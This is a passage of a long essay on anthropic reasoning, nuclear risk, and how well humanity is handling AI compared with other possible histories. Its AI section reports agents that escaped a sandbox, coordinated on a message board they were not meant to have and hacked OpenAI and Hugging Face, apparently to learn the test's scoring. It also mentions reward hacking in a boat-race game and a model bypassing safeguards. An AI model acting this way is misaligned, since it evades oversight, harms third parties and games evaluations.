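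Toby Crisford objects to the anthropic shadow because he takes our survival as evidence that catastrophes are rare. When he repeated this to Reed, Reed replied that with enough worlds, survival is guaranteed somewhere. They are discussing different facts, since Crisford wants to know how dangerous our own world was. Thomas's rebuttal of the shadow supports Crisford here.

### The smaller disasters that didn't happen

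In the comments on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Rohin Shah defends the optimists' view of the nuclear record. No man-made danger has killed 10% of humanity, and he argues that selection effects explain very little of this, because nine-tenths of people would have survived to notice. He also thinks nuclear and biological weapons are far more likely to cause a catastrophe that kills 10% of people than one that kills 90% or more.

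Shah considers the Second World War the strongest example against his view. He puts its death toll at about 2% of humanity, though many estimates are closer to 3%. The war also shows that we can find ourselves living after a disaster that left most people alive. Shah concedes that his argument would be much weaker if most dangers were all-or-nothing. Vaniver, who raised the selection effect, suspected that most dangers so far have not been all-or-nothing.

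Another participant, Rafael Harth, thinks that nuclear weapons probably went off in most branches of the multiverse. He says this requires that the many-worlds interpretation is true, that reasoning about observers works as he thinks it does, and that using nuclear weapons greatly reduces the number of observers. He was unsure about the last condition, which is doubtful because a country could use one or two nuclear weapons without starting a world war. Buck Shlegeris accepted that a nuclear war could have left survivors, so he still lost points for having expected one.

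A commenter on *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argued that if one of the bombs that fell on North Carolina had exploded, the Americans might have realised that it was their own, since they had a bomber overhead and North Carolina was an odd place for the Soviet Union to attack. In that case, most people would have survived, and their history would include an accidental nuclear explosion. If such accidents were likely, we should expect our own history to include one.

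Suppose accidental explosions happen in 95% of worlds, and half of them lead to a war that kills 95% of people. Out of 100 worlds, 5 have no explosion. Another 47.5 have an explosion but no war, and 47.5 have both. Counting the people in each group gives the share who have never had an accidental explosion:

5 ÷ (5 + 47.5 + 47.5 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

If explosions happen in only 5% of worlds, the share is 97%. So the absence of an accidental explosion favours the lower figure by about 11 to 1, even though half of all explosions would lead to near-total destruction.

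Reed replied that an accidental explosion on American soil would have set off a nuclear war because the period was so tense. If that were nearly certain, survivors would be about as unlikely to find such an accident in their past as a nuclear war. But Reed admitted having no good way to settle the question, and said that a single accidental detonation would have changed the assessment significantly.

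The same reasoning applies to accidental explosions in other countries and to small nuclear wars. India and Pakistan, for example, have fought without using their nuclear weapons. Most people would have survived most of these events, so their absence is good evidence that they were unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the chance of an all-out war, because leaders might avoid small nuclear wars by threatening a large one.

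### Why one calculation gives 52% and another 87.5%

Lukas Finnveden used an example in the same 2020 thread to show how much the answer depends on the rule for reasoning about observers. He supposed that humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling dangerous technology, with these chances:

| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 70% | 20% | 10% |
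| Incompetent | 10% | 20% | 70% |

We live in a world where everyone survived. Finnveden assumes that many worlds exist in these proportions, and that only people alive in the current year count as observers.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we ask what share of those people live in a full world like ours. If humanity is competent, 70 of every 100 worlds are full, and another 20 each hold 5% of a full world's population, which together equals the population of one more full world. So 70 out of 71 people (98.6%) live in a full world. If humanity is incompetent, 10 out of 11 (90.9%) do. Because these shares are close, finding ourselves in a full world raises the probability of competence only from 50% to 52%.

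The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds a step, because it favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Competence starts with an advantage of 71 to 11, and we then multiply by the same two shares as before:

(71 × 70/71) : (11 × 10/11) = 70 : 10

That is a probability of 87.5%. Someone who ignored observers and just compared the 70% chance of full survival with the 10% chance would get the same answer, because the extra weight for populous worlds exactly cancels the selection effect. The same happens in the nuclear fine-tuning example, where SIA gives 19 to 1 no matter how many people a war kills.

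So the gap between 52% and 87.5% comes partly from the choice of rule. But SSA gives different answers as well, depending on how many worlds are real and who counts:

| Worlds that exist and people who count, under SSA | Probability that humanity is competent |
|---|---|
| One world, people alive today | 87.5% |
| Many worlds, everyone who has ever lived | 87% |
| Many worlds, people alive today | 52% |
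| Many worlds, people alive today in full worlds | 50% |

The second row assumes that each world had 100 billion earlier people and that a full world has 8 billion now. Those earlier people exist whether or not humanity is competent, so competence hardly changes the total number of observers. But it raises the share of observers who live today in a full world, so being one of those people is good evidence of competence. Finnveden adds that if we counted a huge number of non-human observers whose existence didn't depend on human competence, SSA would give practically the same answer as SIA.

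Counting fewer people makes the selection effect stronger. One commenter on Reed's post wanted to count only people who could think about this kind of question, and suggested that a nuclear war would destroy the cities where universities are. Suppose a war kills half of all people but 90% of scientists. The absence of war then favours a 5% risk of war over a 95% risk by about 10 to 1 if everyone alive counts, but by only about 3 to 1 if only scientists count. It is hard to see why evidence about nuclear safety should be weaker when a scientist considers it.

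Reed counts people living in the 2020s in worlds that were identical until the first nuclear test in July 1945, but also considers counting people from other periods. If 95% of worlds have had a war that killed 95% of their people, the average world now has about 780 million people, compared with around 1 billion in 1820. Reed concludes that living now instead of in the nineteenth century would not be very surprising. That is true, but the selection effect does not stay strong when earlier people are counted, as the second row of the table above shows.

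The result also depends on how many people the disasters kill. Finnveden chose his numbers for illustration and thinks extinction is much less likely than they imply. If the two bad outcomes left 50% and 5% of the population alive, instead of 5% and 0%, the 52% would become 67%. In a later comment on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, he cites an interview in which Anders Sandberg said that selection changes the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two, because near misses also provide evidence.

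There is also a practical argument for the higher figure. Finnveden cites work by the researcher Stuart Armstrong on what people should do when they care about everyone's total welfare and choose a policy for all people in the same position. Suppose everyone in a full world can take a bet that pays $1 if humanity is competent and costs $3 if it isn't. At 52% the bet looks terrible, while at 87.5% it looks good. If everyone takes it, the average result across the two possibilities is:

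½ × 0.7 × $1 − ½ × 0.1 × $3 = $0.20 for each person a full world would hold

Someone who wants people to be better off in total should therefore want them to take the bet, which they will do if they reason as SIA recommends. This is awkward for anyone who wants to base nuclear policy on the 52% figure, though it doesn't prove that 87.5% is the right degree of confidence.

### Simulations and future luck

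Daniel Kokotajlo suggested another reason why we might not find ourselves living after a nuclear war. Perhaps most people with experiences like ours are in computer simulations, and the simulators are not interested in ruined worlds. For example, they might want to learn about advanced civilisations they could trade with, so they would stop a simulation once a war made such a civilisation unlikely to develop. Selection could then be strong even if most people survive nuclear wars.

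Kokotajlo soon doubted that this should change what anyone does. If simulations like these are short, people inside them have little influence on the long-term future, so we should choose as if we were not simulated. Most unsimulated people who see a peaceful history live where nuclear war is rare, so he tentatively concluded that we should treat nuclear war as unlikely. The argument also depends on a guess about what simulators want, for which we have no evidence.

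Some people go further and expect selection to protect them in future. Miller and Turchin discuss quantum immortality, the idea that you will always find yourself in some branch where you survive. In their puzzle, you guess the tenth digit of π before going to sleep, and someone then tosses seven coins. You will wake up only if your guess is right or all seven coins land heads. If you do wake up, the probability that you guessed correctly is:

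0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 93%

Before you go to sleep, your chance of having guessed the digit correctly is 10%, and your chance of waking up is about 11%. Being 93% sure of your guess is sensible only once you have woken up. Being certain beforehand that you will wake up doesn't justify that figure, because the digit is the same in every branch and you can't learn what it is by expecting to survive.

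Turchin takes seriously the possibility that events already favour our survival. One such event would be a war over Taiwan, which would cut the supply of computer chips and slow AI development. A commenter on akarlin's *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) called belief in this kind of protection "literal magic".

Even on the most generous assumptions, selection affects what survivors see without reducing the danger to people alive now. Suppose there is a 10% chance next year of a nuclear war that would kill 95% of humanity. Out of every 1,000 people alive today, averaged over the possible futures, 900 will see no war, 95 will die in one and 5 will live through it. More than 99% of the people still alive a year from now will have seen no war, even though everyone alive today faces a 9.5% chance of being killed in one.

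## How the development of AI compares with other ways it could have gone

Yudkowsky and Shlegeris both treat advanced AI as the most important test. Shlegeris argued about the nuclear record to work out how far to trust people with AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that, however badly our Earth was doing, it would not count as a failure until somebody got the first advanced AI wrong.

We can compare how people are developing AI with other ways they might have done it, though we can't yet rank our history by the outcome. Other histories could have differed in the kind of system people built, who was in charge of it, how much warning they had of the danger, and how institutions responded.

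### Would a better-run Earth do any better?

In 2009 Yudkowsky doubted that a more capable society would handle AI much better. He saw a race between cautious developers and those who aren't cautious enough, and he thought such a society would speed up both. Even an Earth with an average IQ of 140 might have no great advantage. He thought success might depend on "nine people in a basement doing math", and that good coordination could even hurt, because an Earth that turned everyone's attention to the problem might put prestigious bureaucrats in charge of it.

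If he was right, a low rank would barely lower our chance of survival. Suppose the best-run fifth of Earths have a 12% chance of surviving advanced AI, and all the others, including ours, have a 10% chance. Our rank is 40% if ties count as half. Joining the best-run fifth would reduce our chance of catastrophe only from 90% to 88%.

Coordination matters much more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue once it is smarter than its makers. They conclude that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) built with anything like today's methods would kill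 everyone. They want governments to agree on a ban and to monitor every collection of AI chips above a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

If every Earth that builds superintelligence this way dies, an Earth's chance of survival depends mostly on whether it can stop. Suppose the best-run fifth of Earths have a 50% chance of stopping in time and the others have 5%. Our rank is still 40%, but joining the best-run fifth would now make us ten times as likely to survive.

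In 2009 Yudkowsky worried about what a well-coordinated Earth would do if it tried to build safe AI, while in 2025 he wanted Earth to coordinate on not building it, so he has not simply reversed himself. His claim that the fictional world of dath ilan would succeed 97% of the time fits the later view better.

### Models trained on human text

Ten years ago, one could easily imagine powerful AI coming from agents trained from scratch. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and became extremely strong by playing against itself. An AI that learned about the wider world this way might have been very capable without any human concepts, and its makers could have influenced it only through the score it was trained to maximize.

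Scores are a poor way to tell a machine what you want. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing and catching fire, and scored more points than human players without finishing the race.

Large language models, by contrast, begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. We can give them instructions in ordinary words, and many of them write out their reasoning before they act. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this written reasoning gives us an unusual opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also call the opportunity fragile, because further training might make the reasoning less informative and developers might switch to models that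 reason without words.

An incident in July 2026 is evidence for both sides. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran many copies of them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, with some safeguards turned off. The agents escaped a sandbox that was supposed to cut them off from the internet, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

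METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

This resembles the boat race, except that the agent knows how to hack. A pessimist can point out that our systems no longer learn only from human text. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model did most of the work in the hack, and that OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to collaborate more with other agents. The models' fluency makes them easy to instruct, but it also helped hundreds of them organise.

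The optimist can reply that the agents organised in a form people could read afterwards. Investigators might have learned much less from a swarm of agents trained from scratch that exchanged meaningless-looking numbers. OpenAI also claims that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company had a working safeguard but hadn't applied it in this case.

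Text-trained models may be worse for us in another way. They were useful to ordinary customers long before they were dangerous, which attracted enormous investment. If AI research had stayed focused mainly on games, AI might have taken decades longer to become powerful, and people would have had those decades to work on safety.

It is hard to say how much any of this affects our rank. Language models require huge amounts of digital text and fast, cheap chips, and the web and the video game industry provided both. Most histories that branched from ours in 1990 probably have a similar web and video game industry, so they would probably have found the same method and tie with us. Histories that branched in 1945 could differ much more.

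### Competing companies or a state project

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and many of their employees dislike the resulting race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. One signatory added that this would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

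Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, shows how this pressure works. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. We should expect such retreats more often in worlds with many competitors, and this one is evidence that ours is badly placed.

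Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, a team can move faster by taking less care, and the team that finishes first decides how safe the result is. Adding teams or telling them how they compare with one another can make disaster more likely. AI companies give each other much of this information whenever they publish a new model's test scores.

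Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes in a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a safe practice and its rivals copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do this, he claims, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

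Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" (alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its makers intend). He complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

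Whether several companies are safer than one project depends on how many of them have to get it right. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 90% chance of being careful enough. If a single careless company can cause a catastrophe, the chance that all five are careful is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

We would then be better off with one state project if its chance of being careful was above 59%. But Dario Amodei expects careful developers' AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If any three careful companies could protect everyone from the other two, the chance of safety would be about 99%, which few governments could match. Both figures are oversimplified, because the companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

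A government that controlled all AI development in its country could stop without worrying about domestic competitors, but the closest precedent suggests it might not. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else carried on.

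State projects can also keep secrets more easily. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. Russia took thirteen years to admit that the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from a military laboratory. OpenAI doesn't deserve all the credit for its speed, since Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. But a military project would probably not have published a technical report, and its employees could not have signed a public letter.

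A state project might also face a rival state. akarlin discusses a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence before China does. In return for accepting defeat, China would get a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere with its government. akarlin thinks that China would never believe the promise and that a country falling behind would turn to espionage and sabotage.

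Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, a historical accident that anyone who wants to control AI can use. akarlin argues that Taiwan had no special advantage over Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong or Singapore. When a Texas Instruments executive first visited in 1968, he raged about the soy sauce on his steak and had a hostile meeting with the economy minister. The minister later realised that chips would help Taiwan's economy and give America a reason to defend the island, and the company opened a plant there in 1969.

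If twenty countries made the advanced chips used for AI, nobody could easily limit who builds powerful AI. Our history is better in that respect, but this essential industry is concentrated in Taiwan, which two nuclear powers, the United States and China, might fight over.

### How much warning there has been

A warning is most useful when AI systems are advanced enough for us to learn from their misbehaviour, but too weak to do lasting damage. Amodei thinks we are now at that point. He thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense, because studying AI's dangers with the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

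In some possible histories, people presumably get much less warning than we have had. A secret laboratory might go from harmless programs to a superintelligence in a few months, and the first serious incident might be an existential catastrophe. In our history, hundreds of millions of people have used AI systems, and AI agents have attacked a company without hurting anybody.

But we may not have long to act on the warning. Amodei claims that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is a guess, and he runs a company that sells AI. Still, our world is worse placed than one with ten years between its first instructive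 incident and its first catastrophic one.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them. They expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions can change, and they think we can stay in control of it without drastic measures. If they are right, ours is one of the more fortunate possible histories, because the danger comes slowly enough for society to adapt.

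AI companies have changed much faster than that. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that we should expect AI to spread fastest in these companies and more slowly in hospitals and courts. But if the main danger is AI that builds better AI, it could arise inside a company long before hospitals have changed.

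A warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a software vulnerability to get onto the internet. The models had got online by 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

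In September another OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. This time, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI said this had somewhat weakened its competitive position.

We can ask how likely all these events would be in a well-placed world and in a badly placed one. The figures below are invented, and those in the second and third rows are probabilities given that the events in the rows above have happened.

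| What happened | Well-placed world | Badly placed world | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape and do limited harm | 40% | 80% | Badly placed, 2 to 1 |
| Their developer had missed earlier signs | 50% | 80% | Badly placed, 1.6 to 1 |
| The developer pauses after a further incident | 60% | 20% | Well placed, 3 to 1 |
| All three | 12% | 12.8% | Neither |

So the pause almost exactly cancels the bad news. But if developers in badly placed worlds would also pause 40% of the time, perhaps because they fear lawsuits, the evidence favours a badly placed world by about 2 to 1. Someone who thinks only a fairly responsible company would give up weeks of training can reach the opposite conclusion from the same events.

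A world without any such incident would be just as hard to interpret. Its developers might have better sandboxes, or their models might not misbehave until they were strong enough to succeed.

### How institutions have responded

By mid-September, leading figures in AI, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since started working with such evaluators.

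*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. It also reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk as well. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed to set up a direct channel between them for reporting serious incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, he said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved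 in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI alert channel about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick by Cold War standards. They did so before an AI system had caused a disaster that either had to explain to the other. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and almost eighteen years after Hiroshima.

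However, neither government has given up much. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries were still arguing about American restrictions on AI chips when their presidents met (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Governments in one of the worse possible histories could easily sign agreements like these, because talking requires little of them. A binding limit on AI development would be much stronger evidence that our history is one of the better ones, because both sides would have to give something up.

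Anthropic did give something up by acting as it did, though people disagree about how much. On 30 November it announced that it would delay pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Business Standard). Slowing down before anything has gone wrong seems like something a company would do in a world that ranks well among the possible ones.

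Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of Anthropic's delay in starting training. Nobody outside the company can check when it had planned to start or when it actually starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, and it continued to release new products. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

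Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that the changes are useful and estimates how much time they would gain. According to the model described in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the median effects would be:

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
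| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, and all these estimates are very uncertain.

They disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far more than America's lead over China allows, so only an international agreement could provide them. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. Even if Amodei is right about the time needed, the 60- to 90-day rule he wants Congress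 to adopt would delay automated AI research by only about two months.

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In most histories, the people who run the leading AI projects may never ask for limits on their own technology, or they may have had such limits for years before the point at which we began discussing them.

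### What forecasts of catastrophe measure

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Other respondents were asked how likely humans losing control of AI was to cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the second figure should have been lower than the first. Many of the answers were evidently rough guesses.

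In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The tournament took place before the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei's figure is one person's opinion.

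All these forecasts are about danger in our own world. A 5% risk would put us near the bottom of the ranking if most other histories at our stage face 1%, and near the top if most face 30%.

Much of the disagreement between forecasters is also about facts that are the same in every possible history, such as how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. Learning more about such a fact, like learning more about the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, would change the forecasts but might not change how our history ranks among the others.

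News about how people behave can change our rank among possible histories as well as our risk. Both would get worse if we learned that our companies ignore warnings that most other developers would have acted on. A survey of what experts think about our rank would have to ask them to imagine history starting again from 1945 many times and estimate how often people would reach this stage in more danger than we are.

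## What our rank would change in practice

Suppose such a survey put our rank at 30%, and a better one a year later put it at 80%. It isn't obvious that anybody should behave differently. Someone deciding whether to pay for a vaccine factory needs to know how likely a catastrophic pandemic is in our world and how much the factory would reduce that chance. If the factory lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, it does the same good whether the risk in most other histories is 5% or 60%.

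People make a similar objection to the more familiar P(doom), the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that anything above 1% makes AI the most important existential risk, and that we would fund much the same projects at 1% as at 99%. A commenter adds that it is more useful to know how far we can change the risk, and claims that cutting it from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% makes the future ten times as valuable. Only the second cut does, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%. But both add nine percentage points, so they do equal good if the futures they protect are equally valuable.

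A commenter who works on setting priorities disagreed, and would rather have a reliable figure for P(doom) than billions of dollars for reducing risk. Governments need to know the size of the risk to set budgets and to decide whether racing to build advanced AI is more dangerous than letting a rival build it first. That is a good reason to want the probability, but we can't get it from our rank. *Don't focus on updating P doom* argues that a small change in P(doom) doesn't help anyone train a model to write out its reasoning faithfully. A change in our rank would be even less help with that training.

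One odd exception comes from moral theories on which the value of saving humanity depends on how well everybody else is doing, as *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains. Suppose only average welfare matters, and 900 people elsewhere have an average of 50. Adding 100 future people at 60 raises the overall average to 51. If the people elsewhere have an average of 70, adding the same 100 lowers it to 69, so it would be better if those 100 never lived. Someone who believes this and thinks other Everett branches are real has to care how happy people are in them, but our rank on handling risk doesn't measure that.

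### Predicting the next danger

Our rank could help us make forecasts if it came from something that lasts, such as skill at handling dangers. We should expect that skill, but not luck, to carry over to new dangers.

Suppose a history's result on each danger is the sum of lasting skill and luck that is new each time, both following bell curves, and that our record so far is better than 90% of possible histories. If skill and luck account equally for the differences between histories, our expected result on the next danger would be better than about 74% of them. If skill accounts for only a tenth of the differences, that figure falls to about 55%. We can't tell from the nuclear close calls which estimate is closer.

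The skill also has to be useful against the new danger. One commenter on Philip Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) recalled an argument by the psychologist Steven Pinker that very few people want to cause as much harm as they can. One person with poison could set off a $100 million drug recall, and one person with a car could kill dozens, yet such attacks are rare. If Pinker is right, the rarity of malice should still protect us when engineered viruses become easier to make. Another commenter cited the writer Phil Torres in reply, saying that new technology lowers the skill an attacker needs. If we have been safe mainly because people who wanted to kill lacked the skill, we can't count on that for much longer.

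Deciding between Pinker and Torres would greatly improve our forecasts but hardly change our rank, because nearly all possible human histories share the same human nature.

### The worlds that need saving

To estimate what we gain by preventing a catastrophe, people usually multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future. The economist Trammell points out in a post that an effort saves the world only if a catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and that worlds on the verge of catastrophe are not typical.

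Suppose there are equal numbers of sturdy and fragile worlds. A sturdy world has a 10% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 100 if it survives. A fragile world has a 50% risk and a future worth 40, because the quarrels and bad institutions that endanger it would also spoil what came afterwards. The average future is worth 70. Out of 100 worlds, 5 sturdy ones and 25 fragile ones are heading for catastrophe. If someone prevents one of these catastrophes, the chance that they have saved a fragile world is 25/30, or 5/6, and the expected value of the future they have saved is:

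5/6 × 40 + 1/6 × 100 = 50

Someone who used the average of 70 would overvalue the rescue by 40%.

The size of the mistake depends on the danger. An asteroid is as likely to hit a sturdy world as a fragile one, so deflecting it saves a future worth 70 on average. Trammell contrasts asteroids with war. Perhaps people will go on becoming more peaceful until violence disappears, or perhaps we can never get below, say, one world war a century. Preventing a nuclear war disproportionately saves worlds where war persists. If the futures of those worlds contained more suffering than happiness and were worth −40, the average future would still be worth 30, but a future saved from war would be worth about −17. Trammell mentions this as an extreme case, in which war prevents something worse. His more modest conclusion is that some existential risks may deserve more effort than others.

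The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, gives the same reason for valuing survival less: a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated, poorly directed or vulnerable. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to his essay, has an example with a much bigger effect. In it, a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and achieves 19% of the value of the best feasible future, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and achieves 1%. If the two are equally likely, the expected value is 10%. But a world saved from catastrophe has a 95% chance of being badly run, so its expected value is only 1.9%, about a fifth as much.

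Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. Better software might get far more out of existing computers than anyone has so far. AI would then become dangerous sooner, which raises the risk, but a good future could also achieve far more with the same machines. In that case, the worlds that most need saving from AI would have the most valuable futures. Forethought thinks this argument is weaker but accepts that this is debatable.

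A footnote in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* points out that the problem is worse if the danger persists. If sturdy worlds face a 10% risk every century and fragile worlds face 50%, sturdy worlds survive an average of 9 more centuries after a rescue and fragile worlds survive one. The expected future of a rescued world is then 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 9 ≈ 2.3 more centuries, compared with 5 for an average world. A fragile world's future is worth less because it is shorter, even if each of its centuries is as good as any other world's.

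The sturdy and fragile worlds here are different ways our own world might be, for all we know. But the same features would also affect our rank, so we can ask what we should do if we discovered that we rank low because our world is fragile. The future we are protecting would be worth 40 instead of 100, but our chance of losing it would be 50% instead of 10%. Removing the whole risk would gain 0.5 × 40 = 20, twice the 0.1 × 100 = 10 it would gain in a sturdy world. But reducing the risk by one percentage point would gain only 0.4, compared with 1 in a sturdy world. So even if we knew why we rank low, we would still need to know how much our efforts could reduce the risk, as the people who call rank useless would expect.

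### Replies to Trammell

One commenter doubted that we need to think much about which world we save. The commenter argued that we can mostly predict the value of the long-term future from general facts, such as that people tend to seek what makes them happy and that there is no strong reason to think pain is easier to produce than pleasure. Trammell agreed that this might be right, but thought somebody should do the analysis first.

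Another commenter objected that much of the nuclear danger comes from accidents, which aren't evidence that people will always be violent. Trammell conceded that preventing nuclear war might then differ little from deflecting asteroids. But efforts to prevent deliberate attacks would still tend to save the more violent worlds.

A third argued that human nature can change. Letting a child keep an assault rifle because an accident would prove that the child was always going to be reckless would ignore that children grow up. A nuclear war this decade would likewise be poor evidence about what people will be like in a thousand years. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against relying on his war example, but not against the general point. The argument does shrink the discount a lot for dangers that come from our present immaturity. If fragile worlds mature and their futures are worth 90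 instead of 40, a rescued future is worth about 92, compared with an average of 95.

In a 2022 comment, Lukas Gloor found it "a bit fishy" to consider only worlds where one's own contribution makes the difference. Doing so is legitimate in the sturdy-and-fragile example, because a rescue attempt achieves nothing in the 70 worlds that would have survived anyway. Gloor also said that he often reasons this way when comparing projects but isn't sure he has ever reached a useful conclusion, and that complaint is harder to answer.

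The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what would replace us. As a commenter pointed out in 2021, another intelligent species might evolve after a pandemic that killed every human, whereas a hostile AI might take over the Earth and then spread into space. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if only humans died out. If that civilisation's future were worth 20, saving a world from the pandemic would gain 30 instead of 50.

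The most practical suggestion in the thread was to prevent catastrophes by making the world better. One commenter recommended persuading people to care about a wider range of beings. Trammell liked the idea because it would reduce the risk of war only if it made people more compassionate, so the worlds it saved would mostly be good ones.

### Imagining a world that succeeded

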